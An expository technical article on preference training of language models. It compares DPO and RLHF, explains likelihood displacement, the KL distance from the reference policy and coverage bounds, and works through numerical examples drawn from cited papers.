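# Whether extrapolation beyond the reference distribution helps or harms preference-aligned language models

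## Preference training, the reference model and three meanings of extrapolation

A language model takes a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and answers by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next. People, or another model in their place, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers of the preferred kind more often. Most of today's leading chat models have gone through some version of this.

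Preference comparisons cover very few of the answers a model could write. A typical dataset has two answers per prompt, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), there are about 10^235 possible answers of 50 tokens. Preference training therefore always changes the probabilities of answers that nobody compared. Since about 2024, researchers have disagreed over whether those changes tend to make the model better or worse.

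Preference training uses terms from reinforcement learning. The model is called a *policy*, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training starts from the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually a model fine-tuned on good answers.

### From comparisons to a policy

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe a pipeline in which the reference model answers each prompt twice and a labeller marks one response as chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other as rejected ($y_l$). Often the model that wrote the responses is not available. In that case, they fine-tune a model on the chosen responses alone and use it as the reference.

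To get from comparisons to something one can maximise, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the gap:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

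A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only reveal differences in reward.

Simply maximising the reward would be risky, because the reward is an estimate and is most reliable near the text that labellers saw. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for leaving the reference:

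$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence here is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own samples, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

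This problem has an exact solution. Let $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

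A made-up case with three possible responses gives a feel for it. Suppose labellers compared A and B, chose B, and never saw C.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0 | 60% | 27% | 2% |
| B (chosen) | 1 | 39% | 48% | 9% |
| C (never compared) | 4 | 1% | 25% | 90% |

The optimum is 0.68 nats from the reference at β = 1 and 3.8 nats away at β = 0.5. The chosen response, B, gains probability at β = 1 but loses most of its probability at β = 0.5, although its reward is the same in both cases.

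If the reference model had given C a probability of exactly zero, C would have stayed at zero in every column, since zero multiplied by any reward factor is still zero. Real models rarely produce exact zeros, and the proof of generality in the original DPO paper assumes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}>0$ for every response. The relevant case in practice is a probability so small that only a very large reward or a very small β could make the response common.

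### Two routes to the same objective

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first use the comparisons to fit an explicit reward model, a separate network that scores a response to a prompt. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts the KL penalty and updates the policy. Because the samples are new at every step, the reward model keeps scoring text that no labeller has compared, and its errors on that text directly affect the policy's updates.

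Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of both the reward model and the sampling. Its derivation starts by solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the labellers' choices gives the DPO loss:

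$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The *implicit reward* of a response is $s_\theta(y)$, β times the log ratio of policy to reference probability. DPO still learns a reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. It stores that model in the policy's own probabilities.

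The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that during training the log-probability of the chosen response drops by 5 nats while that of the rejected response drops by 12. The margin grows by 0.7 and the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.40, but the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) documents this kind of joint decline in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and notes that the loss does not constrain where the lost probability goes.

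In 2023 the two routes looked interchangeable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. They left open how well a DPO policy generalises outside its training distribution compared with a policy that learns from an explicit reward model.

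The equivalence between RLHF and DPO is looser than the algebra suggests. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own samples, so evaluating it requires drawing those samples, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Importance of Online Data*. RLHF draws them, but DPO trains offline on a fixed dataset, and its regularisation acts only on the responses in that dataset. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same DPO loss also follows from a different objective, which penalises departures from the reference only on responses in the dataset. This objective and the RLHF objective can have very different optimal policies, and the loss alone does not determine which of them training will approach.

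### Three meanings of extrapolation

Researchers use "extrapolation" for at least three things that can happen separately.

One meaning of extrapolation is raising the probability of *unseen responses*, which are responses that do not occur in the preference data. An unseen response can be likely or unlikely under the reference model. If the reference gives a response 5% of the time, two samples will miss it about nine times in ten, so an ordinary answer can easily go unjudged. Response C in the table is unseen but available, though it would be unreachable for $\pi^*$ if its reference probability were zero.

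The literature tends to use "out-of-distribution" for both cases. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) applies it to whatever gains probability when the chosen and the rejected response both lose it, which includes plenty of text the reference model might ordinarily generate. Song and colleagues apply it to responses that have zero probability under the reference model. The choice of algorithm matters a good deal for these zero-probability responses, because RLHF's penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives them any probability, while the DPO loss has no term for a response that is missing from the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, remove this difference by convention, setting the DPO objective to minus infinity for any policy that puts probability where the reference model has none.

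Extrapolation can also mean *moving far from the reference in KL*, which need not involve unseen responses. Suppose a policy always returned one particular chosen response. It would not make any unseen response more likely, but if the reference gave that chosen response a probability of $e^{-80}$ (not unusual for a few sentences of text), the policy's KL from the reference would be 80 nats. Conversely, doubling the probability of an unseen response from 1% to 2% adds about 0.004 nats. KL measures how much the policy has changed overall, regardless of whether anyone judged the responses that became more likely.

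The last meaning is extrapolation of the network's weights. Training takes a model from weights $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, and *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) continues along the same line to $\theta_1+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$ without further training.

### The dispute

In many DPO runs, the probability of the chosen responses falls along with that of the rejected ones, which is called *likelihood displacement*. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely, and nearly all of those were unseen in training. Researchers disagree about whether this shift helps the policy reach better responses or causes it to go wrong.

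An early explanation made the fall look almost inevitable. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from an identity: averaged over samples from the reference, the implicit reward equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

This is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, and it is positive whenever they differ, so the average implicit reward must become negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. If developers built the reference by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference, and their average log probability must fall. In experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses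 fell when the model had first been fine-tuned this way. Without that fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero. The same paper warns that when both fall, training favours "extrapolated responses" over all of the data, which could cause overfitting.

Song and colleagues dispute the premise that the chosen responses alone follow the reference model's distribution. More realistically, they say, the reference model generates both responses in a pair. If the dataset contains only mediocre responses, a policy that improves on all of them has to take probability away from all of them, including the chosen ones. They argue that falling probabilities can therefore be a sign of success. The policy can find a better response if responses share features, because a comparison between two of them then gives information about a third. Where responses share no features,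 DPO can raise the probability of bad unseen responses just as readily as good ones.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the loss constrains the policy badly. There are vastly more possible responses than comparisons, and they prove that, under conditions such as conflicting labels, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while assigning probability to responses outside the data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) add in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this probability can go to harmful responses. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They also observed displacement in models that had not undergone the initial fine-tuning, which suggests that the choice of reference does not fully explain it.

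The table shows why both positions can be right. At β = 0.5 the chosen response B drops from 39% to 9%, which is the correct optimum because C is much better. But the comparison between A and B gives no information about C unless something links them. If C's true reward were −4 instead of 4, the optimum would put B at 83% and C at almost zero. The odds of B against A are 4.8 to 1 in both cases, and the DPO loss on this pair depends only on those odds.

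The two camps also agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Razin and colleagues write that displacement is "not necessarily problematic". They consider it benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The scaling-laws paper, using Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, finds that some fall in the chosen responses' probability is necessary for improvement, up to a point. So hardly anyone argues that the probability of chosen responses should always rise. The remaining dispute is over where the probability goes and what determines this.

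The two sides disagree partly because they model the problem differently. The proof of under-constraint gives every prompt-response pair its own independent coordinate, so learning about one response provides no information about another. Song and colleagues' favourable case assumes shared features that make the reward predictable from a few comparisons. A real language model is somewhere in between. It shares features across responses, but that does not guarantee that it will generalise correctly. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network, which shares parameters across responses, and it too moved probability onto the wrong unseen sequences.

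Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Pipano and colleagues still describe the theory of displacement as partial. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) keeps the distinction between benign and catastrophic cases. It also cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the push against rejected responses dominates DPO's updates and concentrates probability on the token that is already most likely at each position. If that is the main mechanism, much of the displaced probability goes to text the model already favoured, whether or not that text is good.

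## How far the preferred optimum lies from the reference

How far a policy has to move depends mostly on how often the reference already gives good responses. Suppose that a prompt has two kinds of response, good ones with a reward of 1 and bad ones with a reward of 0, and that the reference gives a good one with probability $q$. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of a good response by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the success rate $p$ of the optimal policy satisfies

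$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{1}{\beta}$$

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general equation for training that counts a prompt as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With $k=1$ it reduces to the line above. All good responses gain probability by one common factor and all bad ones lose by another, so the KL depends only on the two success rates:

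$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The table shows what it takes to make good responses 90% likely.

| Good responses under the reference | β needed | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| one in a million | 0.06 | 12.1 |
| never | none | infinite |

If good responses make up one in a million of the reference model's outputs instead of 1%, they are 10,000 times rarer, but the KL divergence increases by only about 8 nats because it grows with the logarithm of the rarity. The β values assume a reward gap of 1. Only the gap divided by β matters, so a gap of 3 would allow a β three times as large.

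Matrenok and colleagues search for the optimum only among responses that the reference can produce, because the KL in the bottom row is infinite. A method that learns from samples has difficulty well before the probability of good responses under the reference falls to zero. If good responses are one in a million, drawing ten samples for each of 1,000 prompts gives about a 1% chance of finding even one, although the optimum is only 12 nats from the reference.

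Training normally uses one β for every prompt, but its effect varies widely between prompts. A β that raises the probability of a good response from 1% to 90% on one prompt would raise it from 50% to 99.9% on another, and from one in a million to only about 0.09% on a third. The KL divergences from the reference are 3.8, 0.68 and 0.005 nats respectively. A small KL on a prompt can therefore mean either that good responses were already likely under the reference or that they were so unlikely that the optimum hardly moved.

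### A bound on the distance

The optimum can't be arbitrarily far away for a given β. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, give a short proof. The reference is itself one of the policies that the objective could choose, and its KL from itself is zero. Since $\pi^*$ maximises the objective, it must do at least as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]$$

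Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}$$

The distance is at most the gain in reward divided by β. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum at β = 0.1 is at most 10 nats from the reference. The bound is fairly loose. In the 50% case the bound is 0.88 nats and the actual distance is 0.37, and in the 1% case the bound is 6.0 and the distance is 3.8. The gap between the bound and the actual distance is exactly the KL divergence with the two policies swapped.

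The bound applies to the ideal optimum, which a trained policy can overshoot. Yamamoto and Kawahara say this is why accuracy dropped late in their own DPO training.

### Reversing a single pair

DPO learns from pairs of responses, and the distance within a pair can be measured as the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference. If the reference assigns the rejected response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the chosen one, the rejected response is about 485 million times more likely. For two responses of 200 tokens, this is an average difference of only 0.1 nats per token.

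The DPO loss measures change relative to the reference, so it starts at $-\log\sigma(0)=0.69$ whichever response the reference prefers. If the reference favours the rejected response by 20 nats, training has to shift the log ratio between the two responses by 20 to make them equally likely. At β = 0.1, that shift gives a margin of 2 and a loss of $-\log\sigma(2)=0.13$. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the reference favours the rejected response by $c$ nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At β = 0.1, correcting an error of 5 nats requires a loss of at most 0.47, and correcting an error of 50 nats requires a loss of at most 0.007.

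While the loss on the 20-nat pair is between 0.69 and 0.13, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still more likely to write the rejected response. Developers who track how often the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response will therefore see high accuracy long before the policy's ranking changes.

Perfect training might not reverse the pair either. If a share $\alpha$ of labellers prefers the chosen response, Chen and colleagues show that the optimum satisfies

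$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 and 75% of labellers in favour, the optimum still makes the rejected response about 8,000 times as likely as the preferred one in the 20-nat example. The preferred response becomes the more likely one only when more than 88% of labellers favour it. The KL penalty is meant to have this effect, since a mild preference is weak evidence against a strong prior.

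Most datasets record only one label per pair, however, and DPO treats that label as if everyone agreed. The optimal ratio is then infinite, and the loss keeps falling as long as the margin grows. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, avoids this by training the margin towards a fixed target of $1/(2\tau)$ nats, where $\tau$ plays the role of β. But if the reference's error is larger than the target, even an IPO loss of zero leaves the pair in the wrong order.

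Chen and colleagues also measured how often DPO corrects the order of wrongly ranked pairs in practice. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, the Pythia run had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after the model had heavily overfitted.

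Four released chat models of 7 billion parameters did no better, ranking only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly on a validation set with four human ratings per pair. Under the formula above, those ratings imply that with perfect training, each model's median accuracy over a range of β values would have been between 93% and 99%.

The size of that gap is less certain than its existence. Longer responses have lower probabilities and labellers tend to choose them, which helps explain why accuracy was below one half. Dividing the log-probabilities by length raised accuracy to 53% or 54%. The ideal figures are also too high, because they treat agreement among four raters as odds of 999 to 1. Even if only 80% of people preferred a response, four raters would all choose it 41% of the time.

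Better rankings also don't necessarily give users better responses. If the reference gives the chosen response a probability of $e^{-80}$ and the rejected one $e^{-60}$, training can reverse their order with almost no change in KL, and users would still never see either response. In the Pythia-2.8B experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's responses) rose together at first, but further from the reference the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The pair-flipping results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether training makes good responses common, which is what matters to users.

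### Moving the reward peak

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of distance from the reference. They kept the reference fixed and moved the peak of the reward so that the best responses were either common or rare under the reference.

Their simplest task is a bandit problem, in which a policy takes a single action and receives a reward. The prompt is one token and the response is ten, all from a vocabulary of 100. The reward is the average of the ten response tokens' scores, and the training methods have access to the true reward. The reference's token probabilities come from a heavy-tailed distribution centred on token 15. The score peaks at token 20 in the near version of the task and at token 70 in the far version. Token 15 scores 0.78 in the near version and almost zero in the far one. The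 reference gives token 70 about an eighth of the probability of token 20. Over ten tokens, a response at the far peak is therefore about a billion times less likely than one at the near peak, a difference of 21 nats.

Three further tasks used language models and rewards based on length. In Min Length, shorter completions are better and the ideal length is zero, which is far from the length of the reference's output. In Mode Length, the ideal is 203 tokens, the average in the data. Skew Length also rewards short completions, but 95% of the responses in its preference data are artificially short, so the data don't resemble the reference's output.

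The methods differ in whether they keep sampling from the policy during training and whether they lower the probability of bad responses. Methods that keep sampling, as RLHF does, are *on-policy*, and the rest are offline. Best-of-N fine-tuning and reward-weighted regression (RWR) only raise the probability of good responses. Best-of-N draws several responses per prompt (ten in the bandit) and trains on the best, while RWR trains on all of them but gives high-reward responses exponentially more weight. DPO and IPO also lower the probability of the rejected response, and PPO lowers the probability of responses that score below average. Best-of-N, RWR, DPO and IPO can all run offline or on-policy.

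The table shows final results on the three tasks with a distant peak. The contrastive method is IPO in the bandit and DPO in the length tasks.

| Method | New samples | Pushes down | Far bandit: reward (higher is better) | Min Length: tokens (lower is better) | Skew Length: tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO/IPO | no | yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy RWR | yes | no | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
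| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO/IPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On-policy DPO or IPO came first or tied for first every time. It also took only 0.4 hours on each length task, while RWR took 15.5. The ranking of the other methods is less certain because some of their reported spreads are larger than their averages. This is true of PPO on Min Length, where the spread is 25.4 tokens, and of offline DPO on Skew Length.

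Sampling new completions during training explains only part of these results. On Min Length, offline DPO reached one-token completions, while PPO and RWR did much worse despite sampling throughout. In the bandit, offline IPO came last. A plausible reason for the difference is that "shorter is better" holds for every pair in Min Length, so a policy can extend the rule to completions much shorter than those it was trained on, whereas the bandit's reward stops rising at token 70. Tajwar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

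When the peak was near, most of these differences shrank. On Mode Length, all the methods came about equally close to 203 tokens, and how recently the policy had generated its training samples made little difference, apart from some instability in the runs that were most on-policy. Using older samples hurt performance much less in the near bandit than in the far one. The offline methods that push down the probability of rejected responses still had an advantage there, but it was smaller. In an even simpler bandit with one-token responses and a near peak, best-of-N beat IPO.

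Offline best-of-N normally ignores the nine responses it doesn't select. When Tajwar and colleagues added a term that lowered the probability of those nine, best-of-N performed as well as IPO in the bandit experiment. The data were the same, so the improvement must have come from the added term.

The larger experiments gave similar results. DPO improved reward more than fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, both for Pythia-1.4B on the AlpacaFarm dataset and for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The probability of chosen responses fell in the Pythia run but rose in the Mistral run. Tajwar and colleagues suggest this is because UltraFeedback's pairs are easier to tell apart, since they often match a GPT-4 response with a GPT-3.5 one. That may be the reason, but the model, the dataset and the reference all differed between the two runs. When the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses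 fall, they write, "this extrapolation might produce good or bad responses".

### Why distance favours new samples and pushing down

New samples help mostly because each round starts from a better policy, so good responses that were rare in one round become common enough to learn from in the next. Suppose a policy learns to imitate the best of ten responses perfectly on every prompt. If the reference succeeds 50% of the time, the best of ten is good 99.9% of the time, so one offline round is enough. If the reference succeeds 1% of the time, the best of ten is good only 9.6% of the time, and further training on the same samples won't help. Drawing ten new responses from the improved policy raises the success rate to 63%, and another round raises it above 99.9%.

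Pushing down helps when the peak is far away because most samples are then bad. Best-of-N discards those samples, while a method that lowers their probability also learns from them. Tajwar and colleagues argue, in line with Ren and Sutherland's finding, that the freed probability goes disproportionately to whatever response is already most likely under the policy. That response is probably good if the peak is near, but it may well be bad if the peak is far. An offline method cannot detect this, whereas an on-policy method will soon sample the bad response, score it and push it down as well. This would explain why combining on-policy sampling with pushing down did best on the distant tasks.

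Tajwar and colleagues offer a more formal account, in which new samples and pushing down both make training "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates quickly on a few high-reward responses. Their analysis compares two ways of moving a policy $\pi_t$ towards the optimum. Supervised methods such as offline RWR minimise a KL of the form $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$, and on-policy methods minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi^*)$. If every response has its own independent parameter, one gradient step changes that parameter in proportion to

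$$\pi^*(y)-\pi_t(y)\quad\text{(supervised)}$$

$$\pi_t(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_t(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi^*)\right]\quad\text{(on-policy)}$$

The on-policy step provably moves probability more aggressively than the supervised step in several situations, such as when two responses are equally likely now but should not be. This result does not cover good responses that are rare, for which the on-policy step is tiny because it is multiplied by $\pi_t(y)$. For example, if there are only two possible responses and the good one has a probability of 1% and a target of 90%, the supervised step changes the log-odds about 13 times as much as the on-policy step.

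So when the peak is far from the reference, those methods are limited by their samples, not by the supervised formula. The formula assumes that training samples come from the target distribution, but offline samples come from the reference. Reweighting would correct for this with unlimited samples, but ten samples at a 1% success rate usually include no good response to upweight.

The same arithmetic limits on-policy methods, which can only reinforce what they sample. This matters less in the bandit and length tasks, where a response slightly closer to the peak earns slightly more reward, so the policy can get there in small steps. Many problems in mathematics and programming give no credit for partial progress. Matrenok and colleagues summarise work from 2025 on such problems and report that reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions the model could already find more likely, an effect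 called *sharpening*. The gains in single-attempt accuracy often shrink or reverse when the model gets many attempts. These studies used automatic checks of correctness instead of human preferences, but they suggest that new samples work best when the optimum is a moderate distance from the reference.

One response is to vary β by prompt. Matrenok and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, training for at least one success in $k$ attempts has the same optimum as ordinary training with a separate β for each prompt. With $k=4$ and a nominal β of 0.15, the effective β is about 1.25 for a prompt the reference model solves 50% of the time and about 0.23 for one it solves 1% of the time. Both values are above 0.15, so the policy moves less on both prompts than it would with $k=1$, but it is held back much more on the easier one. The optimal success rates are 69% on the easier prompt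 and 45% on the harder one. Matrenok and colleagues cite Walder and Karkhanis's 2025 finding that this kind of training restarted learning on hard tasks where single-attempt training had stalled.

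## What an offline loss leaves undecided about unseen responses

Training on a fixed dataset gives no way to detect that a bad unseen response is becoming common, and the DPO loss doesn't prevent this. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that each preference pair gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities, so the total probability of unseen responses is left undetermined.

### A small error on seen responses

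Song and colleagues built a three-response example of what can go wrong. As in the earlier table, A has a reward of 0, B has a reward of 1, and no comparison includes C, but now the reference gives A and B a probability of 50% each and C a probability of zero. Suppose that β = 1 and that DPO learns almost perfectly, except that the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.1 below their optimal values. Their probabilities are then $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of their optimal values, and the remaining 9.5% of the total probability goes to C.

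| Response | Reference | Optimum | Both implicit rewards 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 50% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| B (reward 1) | 50% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| C (never compared) | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |

B is 2.72 times as likely as A in both of the last two columns, so the two columns have the same DPO loss however many comparisons of A and B the developers collect. But the KL from the reference is infinite in the last column, because C has probability there and none under the reference. The share that goes to C is $1-e^{-0.1/\beta}$, which is 63% at β = 0.1 and grows as β gets smaller.

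This counterexample needs only a small error in the learned rewards, whereas earlier ones needed either large errors or labellers who never disagree. IPO has the same weakness, since its target fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's but not their total.

Real language models, however, give every response some probability. If the reference gives C a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ instead of zero, the KL of the policy in the last column drops from infinity to about 2.0 nats, compared with 0.11 for the optimum. Despite this seemingly mild penalty, users still see C about one time in ten, whereas the reference would produce it one time in ten billion.

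C's implicit reward is now about 20 points higher than B's, which is a large error. It has almost no effect on the accuracy condition that Song and colleagues use, because that condition averages the squared error over samples from the reference. C contributes about 400 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the average, while A and B together contribute 0.01.

### What coverage guarantees

Song and colleagues generalise the example with two theorems about *coverage*, meaning how well the reference's samples represent the responses that another policy would produce. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that

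$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy, prompt and response.}$$

If DPO's implicit rewards have mean squared error ε on samples from the reference, then DPO's objective is below the best achievable value by at most a constant times $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is the global coverage constant. Without global coverage, some policy that meets the same accuracy condition has an objective of minus infinity. This worst-case result proves only that such a policy exists, and DPO might still find a better one.

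Reinforcement learning requires a weaker coverage condition if the learned reward stays between $-R'$ and $R'$. By the earlier bound, the optimal policy for such a reward is at most $2R'/\beta$ nats from the reference, so coverage has to hold only for policies inside that KL ball. The shortfall is then proportional to $C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest probability ratio inside the ball and is at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

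$C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ can be enormous because it must cover every policy, including one that always returns the reference's least likely response. It equals one divided by the smallest reference probability, or ten billion in the modified example. With $10^{235}$ possible answers of 50 tokens, at least one must have a probability of $10^{-235}$ or lower, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{235}$. Real models technically satisfy the condition for DPO, but the resulting bound is too loose to be useful.

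The bound for reinforcement learning can be nearly as loose. With $R'=1$ and β = 1, the ball has a radius of 2 nats, and the bad policy in the example just fits inside it, although it makes C almost a billion times more likely. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL can hide exponentially large probability ratios. (χ² penalties, which charge more heavily for large ratios, target this weakness.)

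In this example, the cap on the reward protects reinforcement learning better than the KL ball does. At β = 1, with rewards between −1 and 1, the optimal policy gives a response at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its reference probability, so C's probability stays below one in a billion. At β = 0.1 the factor is $e^{20}$, and C's probability could reach almost 5%. Song and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning with an unbounded reward would fail as DPO does. In practice, developers clip or normalise the learned reward, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

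The theory has since become standard. A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), restates the separation but attributes it to exploration, because good responses that are missing from the data never produce a gradient. The experiments with distant reward peaks showed that this is a real problem, but it is a different one, since Song and colleagues' counterexample works even if C is terrible. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) extends the negative result beyond DPO, with a lower bound for every offline method whose samples come only from the base policy. The bound grows with a measure of coverage.

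### Policies with the same loss

Song and colleagues' example depends on a small error, but Rafailov and colleagues prove in their scaling-laws paper that infinitely many policies can share the lowest loss even without one.

Comparison $i$ becomes a vector $q_i$ with one coordinate per prompt-response pair: +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

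$$\sum_i -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,q_i^{\top}\big(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

Stacking the vectors gives a matrix $Q$ with one row per comparison and one column per possible prompt-response pair. Adding any vector $u$ with $Qu=0$ to $\log\pi$ leaves the loss unchanged. The set of all such $u$ is the *null space* of $Q$, which is very large because $Q$ has far more columns than rows. One such $u$ lowers the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the missing probability can go to an unseen response without changing the loss, because that response's column contains only zeros.

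Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better and neither sees the third. The loss is lowest when the first two have equal implicit rewards. If the reference makes them equally likely, a policy that assigns the three responses probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimises the loss, but so does (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). They also list (0, 0, 1), which is strictly a limit, since the log ratios are undefined at zero.

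This illustration is more informative about the loss than about training. DPO starts at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero. The first two rewards are therefore already equal, so the two labels' gradients cancel and training on both together would leave the policy unchanged.

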